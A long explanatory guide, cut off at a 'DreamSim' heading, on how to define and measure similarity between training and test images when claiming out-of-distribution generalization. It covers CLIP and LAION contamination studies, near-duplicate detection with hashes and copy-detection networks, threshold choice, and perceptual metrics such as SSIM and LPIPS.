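# How to define and measure train–test similarity for claims about out-of-distribution generalization

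## What an out-of-distribution claim says about the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is the ability of a machine-learning model to do well on data that differ from its training data. Developers fit a model to one collection of examples, the training set, and then score it on another, the test set. If both come from the same source, a high score indicates that the model will do well on more data from that source, but it indicates little about other data. Models in use also receive other data, such as scans from a hospital with different scanners, images of a road in unfamiliar weather, or drawings when the training set had photographs. A high score on OOD data suggests that a model will handle some of these differences, which is why developers like to report one.

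Such a claim has two halves. One concerns the model, which must give right answers on the test set, and anyone who has the test set can check that. The other concerns the training data, which must not resemble the test set in the respect that matters. Checking this half takes access to the training data and a way of measuring resemblance. Researchers rarely scrutinize it, as Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*

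*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives the usual formal definition, under which generalization is an OOD problem whenever P_tr(X, Y) ≠ P_te(X, Y). Here P_tr and P_te are the probability distributions that produce the training and test data, X is the inputs, and Y is the correct labels. The survey adds that no model can generalize to test data that bear no resemblance at all to its training data, so anyone who poses an OOD problem has to specify what kind of shift they mean and how large it may be.

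Almost any two datasets differ in distribution, so that difference alone is not a useful definition of OOD. Photographs that two teams collected seven years apart follow different distributions, if only because cameras changed. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticized this definition and separated four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They worried that people might mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. A more useful definition makes the limits explicit: a test set is OOD for a given model if it differs in a stated respect from that model's training data. Anyone who makes the claim must then specify the training data and how the test set differs from it.

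### One test set, two training sets

The first blank, the training data, is easy to overlook because some test sets are themselves known as out-of-distribution. Most of these test sets in computer vision are based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was the field's standard training set for years. Its usual training portion, ImageNet-Train, has about 1.28 million images. To test models trained on it, researchers built variants that keep ImageNet's classes, such as dog breeds, tools and vehicles, but change something else. The sizes below come from the 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues.

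| Test set | What it holds | Images | Usual reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | Photographs from ImageNet's own validation portion | 50,000 | In-distribution |
| ImageNet-V2 | A newer set of photographs on ImageNet's pattern | 10,000 | In-distribution |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of ImageNet classes | 50,889 | OOD |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions: paintings, graphics and other stylized depictions | 30,000 | OOD |
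| ImageNet-A | Images chosen because they are hard for ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet | 7,500 | OOD |
| ObjectNet | Photographs with unusual viewpoints and object positions | 18,574 | OOD |

DomainNet is a separate collection whose images come already sorted by style: real photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and rough doodles ("quickdraw").

The reputations in the last column are true of models trained on ImageNet. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model with a different diet. CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that can be treated as an arrow in a space of as many dimensions. Training pushes the embedding of an image and that of its own caption towards the same direction, and pushes mismatched images and captions apart. The measure of agreement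 is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means the same direction. The length of the arrows drops out.

A trained CLIP model can classify pictures without further training. The user writes one caption for each possible answer ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"). The text network embeds the captions, the image network embeds the picture, and the answer is the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples from the benchmark, but CLIP's training data may still have included dogs or sketches.

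Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. CLIP did worse on the photographs in ImageNet-Val, classifying 63.4% correctly against the ResNet's 77.2%, but much better on ImageNet-Sketch (42.3% against 27.6%) and ImageNet-R (69.2% against 39.8%). If the last two datasets are taken as out-of-distribution tests, as they are reputed to be, these scores suggest that CLIP generalizes out of distribution far better than its predecessors.

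Whether they do depends on what CLIP trained on, and OpenAI never released that dataset. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) summarizes the public details: roughly 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, found with about 500,000 search queries and capped at 20,000 pairs per query. Most outside work therefore relies on an open substitute, which Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) described in *LAION-400M*. They went through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and took every image that had alt text, the short description a web page attaches to a picture. They dropped very small files and very short texts, then used OpenAI's CLIP to embed each image and its text, and discarded pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3. About 413 million pairs remained. The group published links to the images, their CLIP embeddings and a search index,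 so other researchers can look up what was in the training set of a LAION-trained CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed to train CLIP many times, so they reduced the compute required by removing copies and very similar images from LAION-400M. The resulting dataset, LAION-200M, has roughly 200 million images, and a CLIP trained on it performs almost as well as one trained on the full set.

When a training set is open, researchers can check whether a test set deserves its reputation as out-of-distribution (OOD) for it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted the test images that have a near-duplicate (a copy changed only by cropping, resizing, compression or the like) in each training set. For ImageNet-Sketch, they found 18 such images with ImageNet-Train and 1,553, about 3% of the test set, with LAION-400M. For ImageNet-Val, they found 1,336 with ImageNet-Train and 70 with LAION-400M. Similarity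 short of duplication followed the same pattern. LAION-400M is closer than ImageNet-Train to the sketches and renditions, while ImageNet-Train is closer to the validation photographs. The two training sets are about equally close to ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. The claim "ImageNet-Sketch is OOD" is therefore incomplete unless it names the training set. It holds fairly well for a ResNet trained on ImageNet and poorly for a CLIP model trained on LAION.

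ImageNet-C, for years the standard test of robustness to image corruption, consists of ImageNet validation images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. Nobody deliberately put blurred images into ImageNet's training set, but they are common on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and easily found images with the same defects. They concluded that most of ImageNet-C is no longer OOD for models trained on web-scale data, and built a replacement from six distortions unusual enough to be rare online, such as rebuilding each photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures. The replacement may not stay OOD either, since a later crawl of the web may pick up the benchmark itself.

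*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for the related task of detecting unfamiliar inputs, defines a distribution as OOD only with respect to a named reference distribution. In that task, an unfamiliar input typically belongs to a new class, for which the model has no label. In the cases above, the classes stay fixed and the look of the images changes, so a dog drawn in pencil is still labelled a dog. A model trained in several stages has several reference distributions, because an input can be in-distribution for one stage and OOD for another, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*.

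### Five ways to resemble a sketch of a dog

Most disagreements about CLIP begin with the second blank, the respect in which test and training data differ. Suppose a CLIP model correctly labels a test image, a pencil sketch of a dog sitting in profile. At least five kinds of training data could have helped.

The training set may contain an exact copy of the sketch, or a near-duplicate that some website cropped and saved again. If so, the model could have memorized the answer.

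Or the training data may contain another artist's pencil drawing of another dog in much the same pose. No file-matching tool would match the two drawings, but a person who saw them side by side would call them similar.

A third kind of resemblance is defined only relative to a network, by how close a training image's embedding is to the sketch's. The closest image is often the one a person would have picked, because neighbours in CLIP's embedding space tend to share both content and style. But a network might place a photograph of the same breed nearer to the sketch than a pencil drawing of a wolf, and a person might order them the other way round.

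The training set may also contain sketches of any sort, such as teapots, horses or floor plans. None of them looks like the test image, but a model can learn from them what graphite lines on white paper can represent, and learn to ignore the missing colour and texture. These sketches share a domain with the test image. A domain is a group of data with a common style, source or recording condition.

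Lastly, the test image may be a sketch of a dog when the training data contains sketches of cats and photographs of dogs but no sketches of dogs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) use this example in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* to define their second question, which is about compositional generalization. They say a model generalizes compositionally if it accurately classifies new combinations of factors that occurred in training but never together.

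People who say that a model "generalizes" may mean to rule out any of these. The table lists each version of the claim with the training data that would undermine it.

| Claim about the sketch of a dog | Training data that refute it | Training data that leave it standing |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is not memorized" | The same sketch, or a near-duplicate of it | Other drawings of dogs |
| "The model copes with pictures unlike any in its training set" | A different drawing that people judge to look alike | A sketch of a teapot |
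| "The test image is far from the training data" | An image whose embedding is closer than a stated threshold | Images beyond the threshold, whatever they show |
| "The model generalizes to unseen styles" | Any sketch, of anything | Photographs of dogs, in any number |
| "The model recombines what it knows" | Any sketch of a dog | Sketches of cats together with photographs of dogs |

Finding a copy of the dog sketch in the training set refutes only the part of the claim about the data. The model could have memorized the answer, but it might also have recognized the dog without the copy. Finding out would require retraining the model without the copy.

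A claim about recombination, the last row, requires that the parts be present in the training data. Otherwise, a model might fail on a held-out combination because it had never seen one of the parts. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), a study of image generators, lays out all combinations of two skills on a grid and trains on only some of the cells, chosen so that every value of each skill occurs at least once. The share of combinations included in the training data also matters. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) trained small CLIP-style models on synthetic scenes with one or two objects and varied the share of possible objects in the training set from 10% to 90%. Although the test objects were always absent from the training data, recognition of them rose from hardly better than a baseline that ignores which attributes belong together at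 low coverage to nearly perfect at high coverage.

### Why one clean result does not carry over

Ruling out one of the five resemblances does not necessarily rule out the others, though a negative finding on one is often taken that way. If a search finds no copy of the dog sketch, the training set may still contain a lookalike, and removing every lookalike still leaves the teapots and the horses. Inference does work in the opposite direction to some extent, since a training set with no sketches has no copy of this sketch and no other sketch of a dog. But confirming that there are no sketches requires a reliable way of recognizing them, and a photograph of a dog could still be a close neighbour in some embedding space.

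CLIP is the clearest example. In 2023 Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed from LAION-200M every image that was closer to a test image, in embedding space, than any image in ImageNet-Train was. Doing this for all six test sets in the first table at once removed about 12 million images and left 187 million. By this measure, the remaining data were no more similar to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet itself. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined the same data with a domain classifier, a model trained on human labels to distinguish natural images (photographs or something photograph-like) from renditions. At least 7.9% of LAION-200M, some 16 million images, were renditions, as were at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset. The pruning had removed the renditions that most resembled the test images but left most of the others.

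The second study named the two situations. Sample contamination means the training set contains copies or near-copies of particular test items. Domain contamination means it contains items of the test set's style or source, but not the test items themselves. The pruned dataset had little sample contamination left but a lot of domain contamination. The two studies retrained CLIP on differently cleaned data and came to different conclusions about how well it generalizes. Both conclusions can be right because they concern different rows of the table.

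Domain contamination is a matter of degree, even in datasets assumed to have none. According to the same classifier, at least 0.4% of ImageNet-Train, or about 5,000 images, consists of renditions, although the dataset is usually treated as photographs. A strict claim that these styles were unseen in training would therefore be false even for the ResNet, though few people would object to it at that level of contamination.

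Partial exposure to a test domain during training can lower a model's score, so contamination doesn't always inflate the result. Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of photographs and DomainNet styles, then tested each on the same set of sketches. A model whose training data included several other drawing styles but no sketches reached 30.1% accuracy. Adding sketches of classes other than the tested ones lowered accuracy slightly, to 28.1%. One likely reason is that the model learns to label every sketch as one of the classes that appeared as sketches in its training data, and those classes were among the possible answers. When the added sketches were instead of classes not on the list of answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. With sketches of the tested classes in the training data, it reached 44.3%. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the domain was absent from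 training. Success on an unseen style also doesn't establish that a model will succeed on unseen combinations of class and style when the style is familiar.

### What every measurement has to settle

Measuring any of these resemblances requires choosing a unit of comparison, a similarity function, an aggregation method, and a reference point or threshold. Published results often state only one or two of these choices.

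The unit is the thing being compared, and the choice of unit can greatly change how many duplicates are found. Schuhmann and colleagues removed duplicates from LAION-400M by matching web address and alt text, so a picture that appeared at two addresses passed the filter twice. Comparing image embeddings later cut the dataset to about half its size. The unit can also be an image with its caption, a pair of labels such as "dog, sketch", or an entire dataset. The claim about recombination requires the pair of labels, because no single training image can show that a combination is missing.

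Measuring similarity also requires a function that compares two units. Matching file contents gives a yes or no. Cosine similarity gives a score that depends on the measuring encoder, the network that produces the embeddings. A domain classifier determines only whether a training image is of the same kind, regardless of the particular test image. These functions can give different results for the same two pictures. If a website mirrors the dog sketch left to right, the two files share almost nothing byte for byte, but a person sees the same drawing and an encoder will probably give the two nearly the same embedding.

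Aggregation is less visible and does at least as much to the result. Comparing the 50,889 images of ImageNet-Sketch with 400 million training images yields about 20 trillion similarities, and somebody has to boil them down. Taking the average over the training set would hide exactly what a search for contamination is after, because one perfect copy among 400 million images does not move an average. The usual choice is the maximum. For a test image t and a training set D,

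s_test(t) = max over x in D of s(t, x),

which is the nearest-neighbour similarity, the similarity of the test image to the training image most like it. That still leaves one number for each test image. A researcher can average these, report the share above some value, or keep the whole set. For domain contamination the natural summary is different again: the share of the training set, or the absolute number of images, that belongs to the test domain. The two can point in different directions, as a small percentage of a web-scale dataset may be several times the size of ImageNet.

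Finally, a similarity score means little without a reference point. After looking at examples, the LAION group set 0.3 as the lowest acceptable cosine similarity between an image and its text. Between two images, even a higher score can indicate a poor match. In the 2023 study, sketches whose nearest neighbour in LAION scored 0.38 had no real counterpart there. Mayilvahanan and colleagues avoided picking a number by using ImageNet-Train, the dataset for which the test sets were designed, as the reference. They counted an image as too similar to a test image if it was more similar than anything in ImageNet-Train. A domain classifier also needs a cut-off, the confidence at which it labels an image a rendition. With the strict setting that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used in 2024 to keep mistakes rare, 7.9% of LAION-200M is classified as renditions, or 16 million images. With the classifiers'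 default setting, the share is 13.9%, or nearly 28 million images.

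## Find exact copies and near-duplicates of test images

The search for copies usually comes first, because it takes the least work and because copies undermine even the most modest claim, that the model did not memorize its answers. It also has the clearest definition of a match. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) counts two images as copies if and only if both come from the same two-dimensional source image. By this definition, a cropped scan of a pencil sketch is a copy of the sketch, but a second photograph of the same dog, taken a moment after the first, is not a copy of the first.

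*The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) describes a range of copies, from files that are identical bit for bit, through near-exact copies with changes people can hardly see, such as heavier compression, to edited copies with crops, new colours or pasted-in text. Different pictures of one object, and pictures of the same kind of object, are less similar still and don't count as copies. Hashes are enough to find identical files, but edited copies are harder to find and require a trained network, a similarity threshold and a person to check the results.

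### Hash the files, then the pixels

A file hash such as MD5 turns a file into a short code. Identical files always get the same code, and different files almost never share one by accident. The auditor hashes every test and training image and looks for codes that occur in both sets. This method needs no threshold and gives almost no false matches, but it misses copies that a website has re-saved at another quality setting, because changing even one bit of a file gives a completely different code.

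Hashing the decoded pixels instead of the file is slightly better because it ignores file names, folders and embedded metadata. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) reports such a check on public collections of leaf photographs. The hashes showed that all the grape images in PlantVillage are also in New Plant Diseases, and that a third collection overlaps completely with the same group. Classifiers trained on one collection had scored almost perfectly on others, but part of this apparent generalization came from testing on training images. A collection from Portugal had no matches with the rest, which supports treating it as independent, although this check would have missed resized copies.

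Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes. A simple one shrinks the picture to a grid of 9 by 8 grey pixels and records which pixel is brighter in each pair of neighbours in a row. The auditor then counts how many of the resulting 64 bits differ between two pictures. Resizing or recompressing a picture flips few bits, but cropping or mirroring it flips many because the content moves to other cells of the grid. Internet companies use image fingerprints on a large scale; Douze and colleagues mention Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which identifies known images of child abuse.

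### Use a network trained to recognize copies

A copy-detection descriptor is an embedding from a network designed to give an image and its edited copies vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and every other image a vector that points in a different one. Recent audits mostly use either SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), which Pizzi and colleagues built at Meta, or the network with which Shuhei Yokoo won a track of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge.

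SSCD learns without labels. Training takes a batch of N images and makes two altered versions of each by cropping, mirroring, blurring, recolouring, rotating, compressing or pasting text and emoji on top. The network turns all 2N versions into embeddings. For a version i whose partner is j, training in its basic form minimizes

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s(i, k)/τ) ],

where s is cosine similarity and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the closest rivals count. The loss is small only if the two versions of one image are much closer to each other than to anything else in the batch. Since i and j differ in nothing but the alterations, the network learns to ignore crops and edits. A different photograph of the same dog gets no special treatment. It is one more rival in the sum, and training pushes it away like any other.

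A further term strengthens the separation:

L_entropy = −(1/N) Σ_i log min_j ‖z_i − z_j‖,

where z_i is the embedding of version i and j runs over versions of other source images. The logarithm is steep near zero, so the term acts strongly on embeddings that almost touch and hardly at all on distant ones. Pizzi and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with different weights on this term. As the weight went up, copy detection improved and the accuracy of ImageNet classification went down. The two tasks pull in different directions: a classifier profits when all dogs lie close together, and a copy detector needs them apart.

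The challenge itself asked whether a query image was an edited copy of any of a million reference images, and most queries were copies of nothing. Yokoo (2021), in *Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction*, trained on alterations so harsh that a person could barely recognize many of the results. The method also compares each image with a store of 20,000 embeddings from recent batches, which supplies far more rivals than a single batch. After training comes a correction. For an image with embedding x, the method finds the ten nearest embeddings in a set of images known not to be copies, and computes

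x ← x − (0.35/10) · (sum of the ten),

then rescales x to length 1. This moves the image away from pictures that merely resemble it.

Yokoo placed first among the entrants eligible for the prize; another team scored higher but did not share its full solution. Yokoo's network found 55% of the copies in the final round at a setting where 90% of its reported matches were right. The organizers had made their edits harder than those common on the web, so an audit of a training set should find a larger share, though no search of this kind finds every copy.

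### Search, and choose a threshold

The auditor now has an embedding for every image and needs to find the nearest training image for each test image. Approximate search avoids comparing every pair. Libraries such as FAISS can group embeddings into clusters and compare a query only with the nearest clusters, or compress the embeddings so that each comparison takes less computation. Douze and colleagues describe a system at Facebook, built on FAISS, that checks billions of images a day against hundreds of millions of stored ones. Approximate search sometimes misses the true nearest neighbour, so it is worth planting some known copies to check whether the search finds them.

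A search returns a nearest neighbour for each test image whether or not a copy exists, so someone has to choose the similarity threshold above which the search flags a pair as copies. A threshold can be judged by its precision, the share of flagged pairs that really are copies, and its recall, the share of all copies that the search flags. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

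Several later audits took their threshold from *DataComp* (2023), which assembled 12.8 billion image–text pairs for training CLIP-style models. *DataComp* used Yokoo's network and flagged any image with a cosine similarity above 0.604169 to an image from its evaluation sets. On data from the 2021 challenge, this gave a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8. OpenAI's CLIP, tested as an alternative, needed a threshold of 0.96 to reach the same precision, and its recall was then 0.02. Yokoo's network also did better on milder changes that occur on the web, such as compression, mirroring, rotation and loss of colour, except for very strong stretching. A general-purpose encoder is therefore a poor choice for finding copies, and a threshold is meaningless without the name of the network, because a similarity of 0.6 can be a strong match for one network and no match for another.

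The precision of 0.9 doesn't carry over to other data either. In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained CAFT, a CLIP-like model for long captions, on about 27 million web images. They checked 25,417 test images with the same network and the same threshold. The search produced 1,195 candidate pairs, but manual inspection confirmed only 15 overlapping test images. If each of these accounts for one pair, precision was a little over 1%.

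The false positives came from the rarity of copies and the number of comparisons, not from a fault in the network. In the challenge data, one query in five was a copy. CAFT's test sets contained hardly any copies, and comparing its 25,417 test images with 27 million training images meant checking nearly 700 billion pairs. At that scale, even a tiny rate of chance resemblance produces a thousand false positives. Douze and colleagues had warned that when true copies are rare, false positives grow much faster with scale than missed copies do. DataComp's own result calls for the same caution, because its filter flagged about 2.8% of 16.8 billion downloaded image–text pairs, or some 470 million. Some may be real copies, since popular pictures recur on thousands of websites, but it would be rash to assume that nine in ten are.

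A high count of near-duplicates can also be right. *ViCLIP-OT* (Tran, Nguyen and Pham, 2026) trained a Vietnamese image–text model on UIT-OpenViIC, a dataset whose images mostly came from Google and Bing searches in Vietnamese, then used SSCD with a threshold of 0.8 to search two benchmarks for near-duplicates of the training images. The search flagged 401 of the 558 test images (72%) in KTVIC, a benchmark of everyday scenes in Vietnam, and none of the 3,600 photographs from around the world in Crossmodal-3600. Most likely the two Vietnamese datasets picked up many of the same web images. The flagged images are not confirmed copies, and Vietnamese street scenes will resemble each other more than they resemble scenes from elsewhere, but a threshold that flagged none of 3,600 photographs is unlikely to have produced 401 false matches among 558.

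*FineVision* (2025), a large open training collection for vision-language models, also used SSCD to compare its images with 66 benchmarks, but set the threshold at 0.95 to limit false positives. The released collection still contains the flagged images because high similarity does not prove contamination, so anyone who trains on it has to decide what to remove.

### Look at the candidates

Between 0.8 and 0.95 no theory says where copies begin, and the remedy is to look. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, show how to organize this. They studied CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels), each with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. They trained a small network on the training images, used it to find the nearest training image for each test image, and sorted the pairs by distance. An annotator then went down the list, saw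 both pictures along with their pixel-by-pixel difference, and put each pair into one of four classes:

- exact duplicate: almost all pixels agree;
- near-duplicate: the same camera shot with different processing;
- very similar: different content, though one has to look twice to notice;
- different.

The annotator stopped after 20 "different" pairs in a row. This rule limits the work without relying on a threshold. It assumes that the network has sorted the pairs well, since the annotator would never see a copy far down the list.

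They found that 286 CIFAR-10 test images (2.9%) and 891 CIFAR-100 test images (8.9%) had duplicates in the training set. The better-known figures of 3.3% and 10% also include duplicates within the test set. None of the CIFAR-10 pairs was an exact duplicate, so pixel hashing would have found none of them.

Their counts include the "very similar" pairs, which are not copies by Pizzi and colleagues' definition. Which pairs to count as duplicates is a matter of judgement, and the choice affects the result. For example, an earlier count by another group put duplicates in CIFAR-10 at 8%. An auditor who reports each type of pair separately lets readers decide which types to count.

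### What searches of large training sets have found

Once developers trained on hundreds of millions of images, copies of test images became hard to avoid. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) describes image models that Google trained on JFT-300M, an internal collection of 300 million images. Before training the largest model, the developers removed all exact copies and near-duplicates of test images, fewer than 50,000 in total. OpenAI's CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), reports a search for overlap between the training data and 35 evaluation datasets, nine of which had none. The median overlap was 2.2% and the average 3.2%, and the overlap rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Outsiders cannot repeat the search because the training data are not public.

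Researchers can search LAION-400M for duplicates of test images because the dataset is open. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted a test image as duplicated if at least one training image was within a distance of 0.05 of it in a CLIP model's embedding space. The counts given earlier for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Val are part of a wider comparison.

| Test set | Images | With a near-duplicate in ImageNet-Train | With a near-duplicate in LAION-400M |
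|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 50,000 | 1,336 (2.67%) | 70 (0.14%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 (0.04%) | 1,553 (3.05%) |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 (0.35%) | 297 (0.99%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 (0.13%) | 5 (0.07%) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 10 (0.10%) | 24 (0.24%) |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

These counts could be too low or too high. DataComp's test suggests that CLIP embeddings with a strict cut-off, the
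combination used here, miss most heavily edited copies, though that test used a smaller CLIP model and harder edits than usual. CLIP also tends to place pictures with the same content and style close together, so some of the 1,553 matches may be different drawings that look nearly the same. A count made with a copy-detection network and checked by hand would be more trustworthy. The comparison between the two training sets is more reliable than any single count, because both columns were produced with the same measure.

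### Work out how much copies can raise a score

Let f be the share of test images with a copy in the training set, a_dup the accuracy on those images, a_rest the accuracy on the others, and a_all the accuracy on the whole test set. Then

a_all = f · a_dup + (1 − f) · a_rest,

and the score falls by

a_all − a_rest = f · (a_dup − a_all) / (1 − f)

when the auditor drops the copied images from the test.

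A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scores 49.39% on ImageNet-Sketch. On sketches whose nearest neighbour in LAION has a similarity close to 1, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured about 69%. With f = 3.05%, the accuracy on the other sketches is

(0.4939 − 0.0305 × 0.69) / 0.9695 ≈ 0.488.

Dropping the copies therefore lowers CLIP's accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. The drop could be at most 1.6 points, which would happen if CLIP had classified every copied sketch (3.05% of the images) correctly. The ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scores 27.6% on the same sketches, nearly 22 points below CLIP, so copies of test images explain very little of CLIP's lead. Copies also add little to the ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Val, at most 0.6 points, given that 2.67% of ImageNet-Val is duplicated in ImageNet-Train and the ResNet's overall accuracy is 77.2%.

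Even this small figure may overstate memorization, since sketches that many websites have copied may be clean, typical ones that a model would recognize anyway. But the formula leaves out any way that learning from a copied sketch helped the model recognize other sketches.

The effect is larger in CIFAR-100 because both f and the advantage on copies are larger. Barz and Denzler trained a ResNet-110 that misclassified 26.1% of the test set but only 2.9% of the images with duplicates. By the formula, dropping the 8.9% with duplicates would raise the error to about 28.3%. They instead replaced the duplicates, including those within the test set, with new images and measured an error of 29.2%. Across six networks, the error rose by an average of 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10. Only one pair of networks swapped ranks on CIFAR-10, and none did on CIFAR-100. Copies had lowered every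 model's measured error by a similar amount, so they distorted claims about how well models generalize more than claims about which model is better.

The CIFAR network got 97% of its duplicated images right, and CLIP got only about 69%. One likely reason is that a duplicate in CIFAR's training set usually comes with the same label as the test image, while a copied sketch in LAION comes with whatever text a website put next to it, such as "free printable colouring page", which doesn't name the object in the sketch.

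### Clean the test set or the training set

Removing the copied images from the test set takes little work and can be done for a model that is already trained. Woo and colleagues removed their 15 images with the matching captions and scored three models again; no model's average changed by more than 0.02 points. However, the test set shrinks, the new score is no longer comparable with published ones, and the model has still trained on the copies. If the test set is badly contaminated, few images may be left. Tran and colleagues removed 401 images from KTVIC's test portion, which left only 157. To compensate, they also tested on the 1,305 images that survived the same filter in KTVIC's training portion, which their model had not used. They did not remove the copies from their own training set instead because it had only 9,088 images and they did not want to make it smaller.

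Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates, which keeps the test set at full size but requires finding and labelling new images that match the old ones in difficulty.

Removing copies from the training set keeps the test set whole and its scores comparable, and the model never sees the copies. However, the developer has to remove them before training or train the model again. BiT's developers tried this approach, and for models they had already trained, they removed near-duplicates from the test sets instead, which barely changed the results.

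Developers can use a looser threshold when they delete matches from the training set than when they delete them from the test set. A false alarm in the training set removes one image out of millions, so they can also skip the manual check. *Training CLIP models on Data from Scientific Papers* (2023) applied DataComp's threshold in this way to figures from research articles and lost 0.7% of the images from one archive and 0.4% from another. A false alarm in the test set removes a scarce image, and the images lost tend to be those that most resemble the training data. If Woo and colleagues had deleted every candidate without looking at it, they could have lost more than a thousand good test images to remove 15 bad ones.

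### Why the domain survives a search for copies

Neither route addresses domain contamination, because a copy detector is trained to give different sketches different embeddings. Deleting LAION's copies of the 1,553 duplicated test sketches would leave nearly all of its drawings in the dataset.

ObjectNet shows the same thing for photographs. It has no near-duplicates in LAION-400M, even though LAION contains many photographs of the same kinds of object. The repaired CIFAR test sets are another example. Barz and Denzler took their replacement images from the collection that had supplied the originals, to keep the domain the same. A good score on those sets is evidence against memorization, but it is still an in-distribution score.

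Lookalikes survive for the same reason as other sketches do. Finding them takes a measure that agrees with people about what looks alike.

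## Choose what should count as looking alike

A red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape, and the pictures alone don't determine which resemblance is stronger. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) use this example in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* to show that people can hold many senses of similarity in mind at once. A similarity function returns a single number, so it must use one sense, counting some differences heavily, others lightly and some not at all. For the dog sketch, this weighting determines whether the closest training image is another dog or another pencil drawing.

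### Pixels and windows

The oldest measures compare pixels at the same position. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the mean squared difference between two pictures on a logarithmic scale. It hardly reacts to blur, which changes each pixel a little and the look of the picture a lot. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik and two colleagues published in 2004, compares small windows instead. For windows x and y at the same place in the two pictures,

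SSIM(x, y) = [(2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)],

where μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² its variance, σ_xy the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

SSIM changes little when brightness or contrast changes modestly, but it is sensitive to movement. *MS-GS* (2025), a paper on rendering 3D scenes from photographs, shows PSNR and SSIM falling steeply when one picture shifts by a few pixels. SSIM also works poorly on sketches, because any window that is blank white in both pictures scores exactly 1. A sketch of a chair can therefore score higher against a sketch of a dog than a second dog sketch does, if the chair's blank margins match better. SSIM is useful for measuring how much a known edit changed a picture, but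 close to useless for finding lookalikes in a training set.

### LPIPS: features weighted by human judgments

Zhang and colleagues compared pictures by the internal features of an image-recognition network instead of by their pixels. Their measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), is a distance, so lower values mean more similar pictures. To fit it, they cut patches of 64 by 64 pixels from photographs, small enough to keep the content of the picture from swaying people's judgments. They distorted each patch in two ways, for example with noise, blur, compression or a small shift, and asked people which version was closer to the original. Their dataset, BAPPS, holds about 484,000 of these choices.

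To compare two patches x and x₀, LPIPS runs both through the network and takes the features at several layers. It rescales the feature list at each position to length 1, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds up the squared differences:

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ^l_hw − ŷ^l_0hw) ‖².

Here l runs over layers, H_l and W_l are the height and width of layer l, ŷ^l_hw and ŷ^l_0hw are the rescaled features of the two patches at position (h, w), w_l holds the weights, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. In the standard version, the human judgments determine only the weights w_l (1,472 in total for the VGG network), and the network itself is unchanged.

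People do not always agree on these patches. If a share p of people picks one version, two randomly chosen people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability averaged 73.9% over the test sets, which is the practical ceiling for a measure. SSIM reached 63.1%, and three recognition networks reached 67.0% to 68.9% before any fitting. Fitting the weights added 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the output of real image-processing algorithms. Networks with random weights did little better than the old measures, so most of LPIPS's agreement with people comes from what the network had already learned about images.

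LPIPS still compares features position by position, so if a dog's head is on the left in one sketch and on the right in the other, it compares the head with blank paper. It is also awkward to search with, because the first VGG layer alone produces about 3.2 million numbers for a 224 by 224 pixel image.

### DreamSim: whole images

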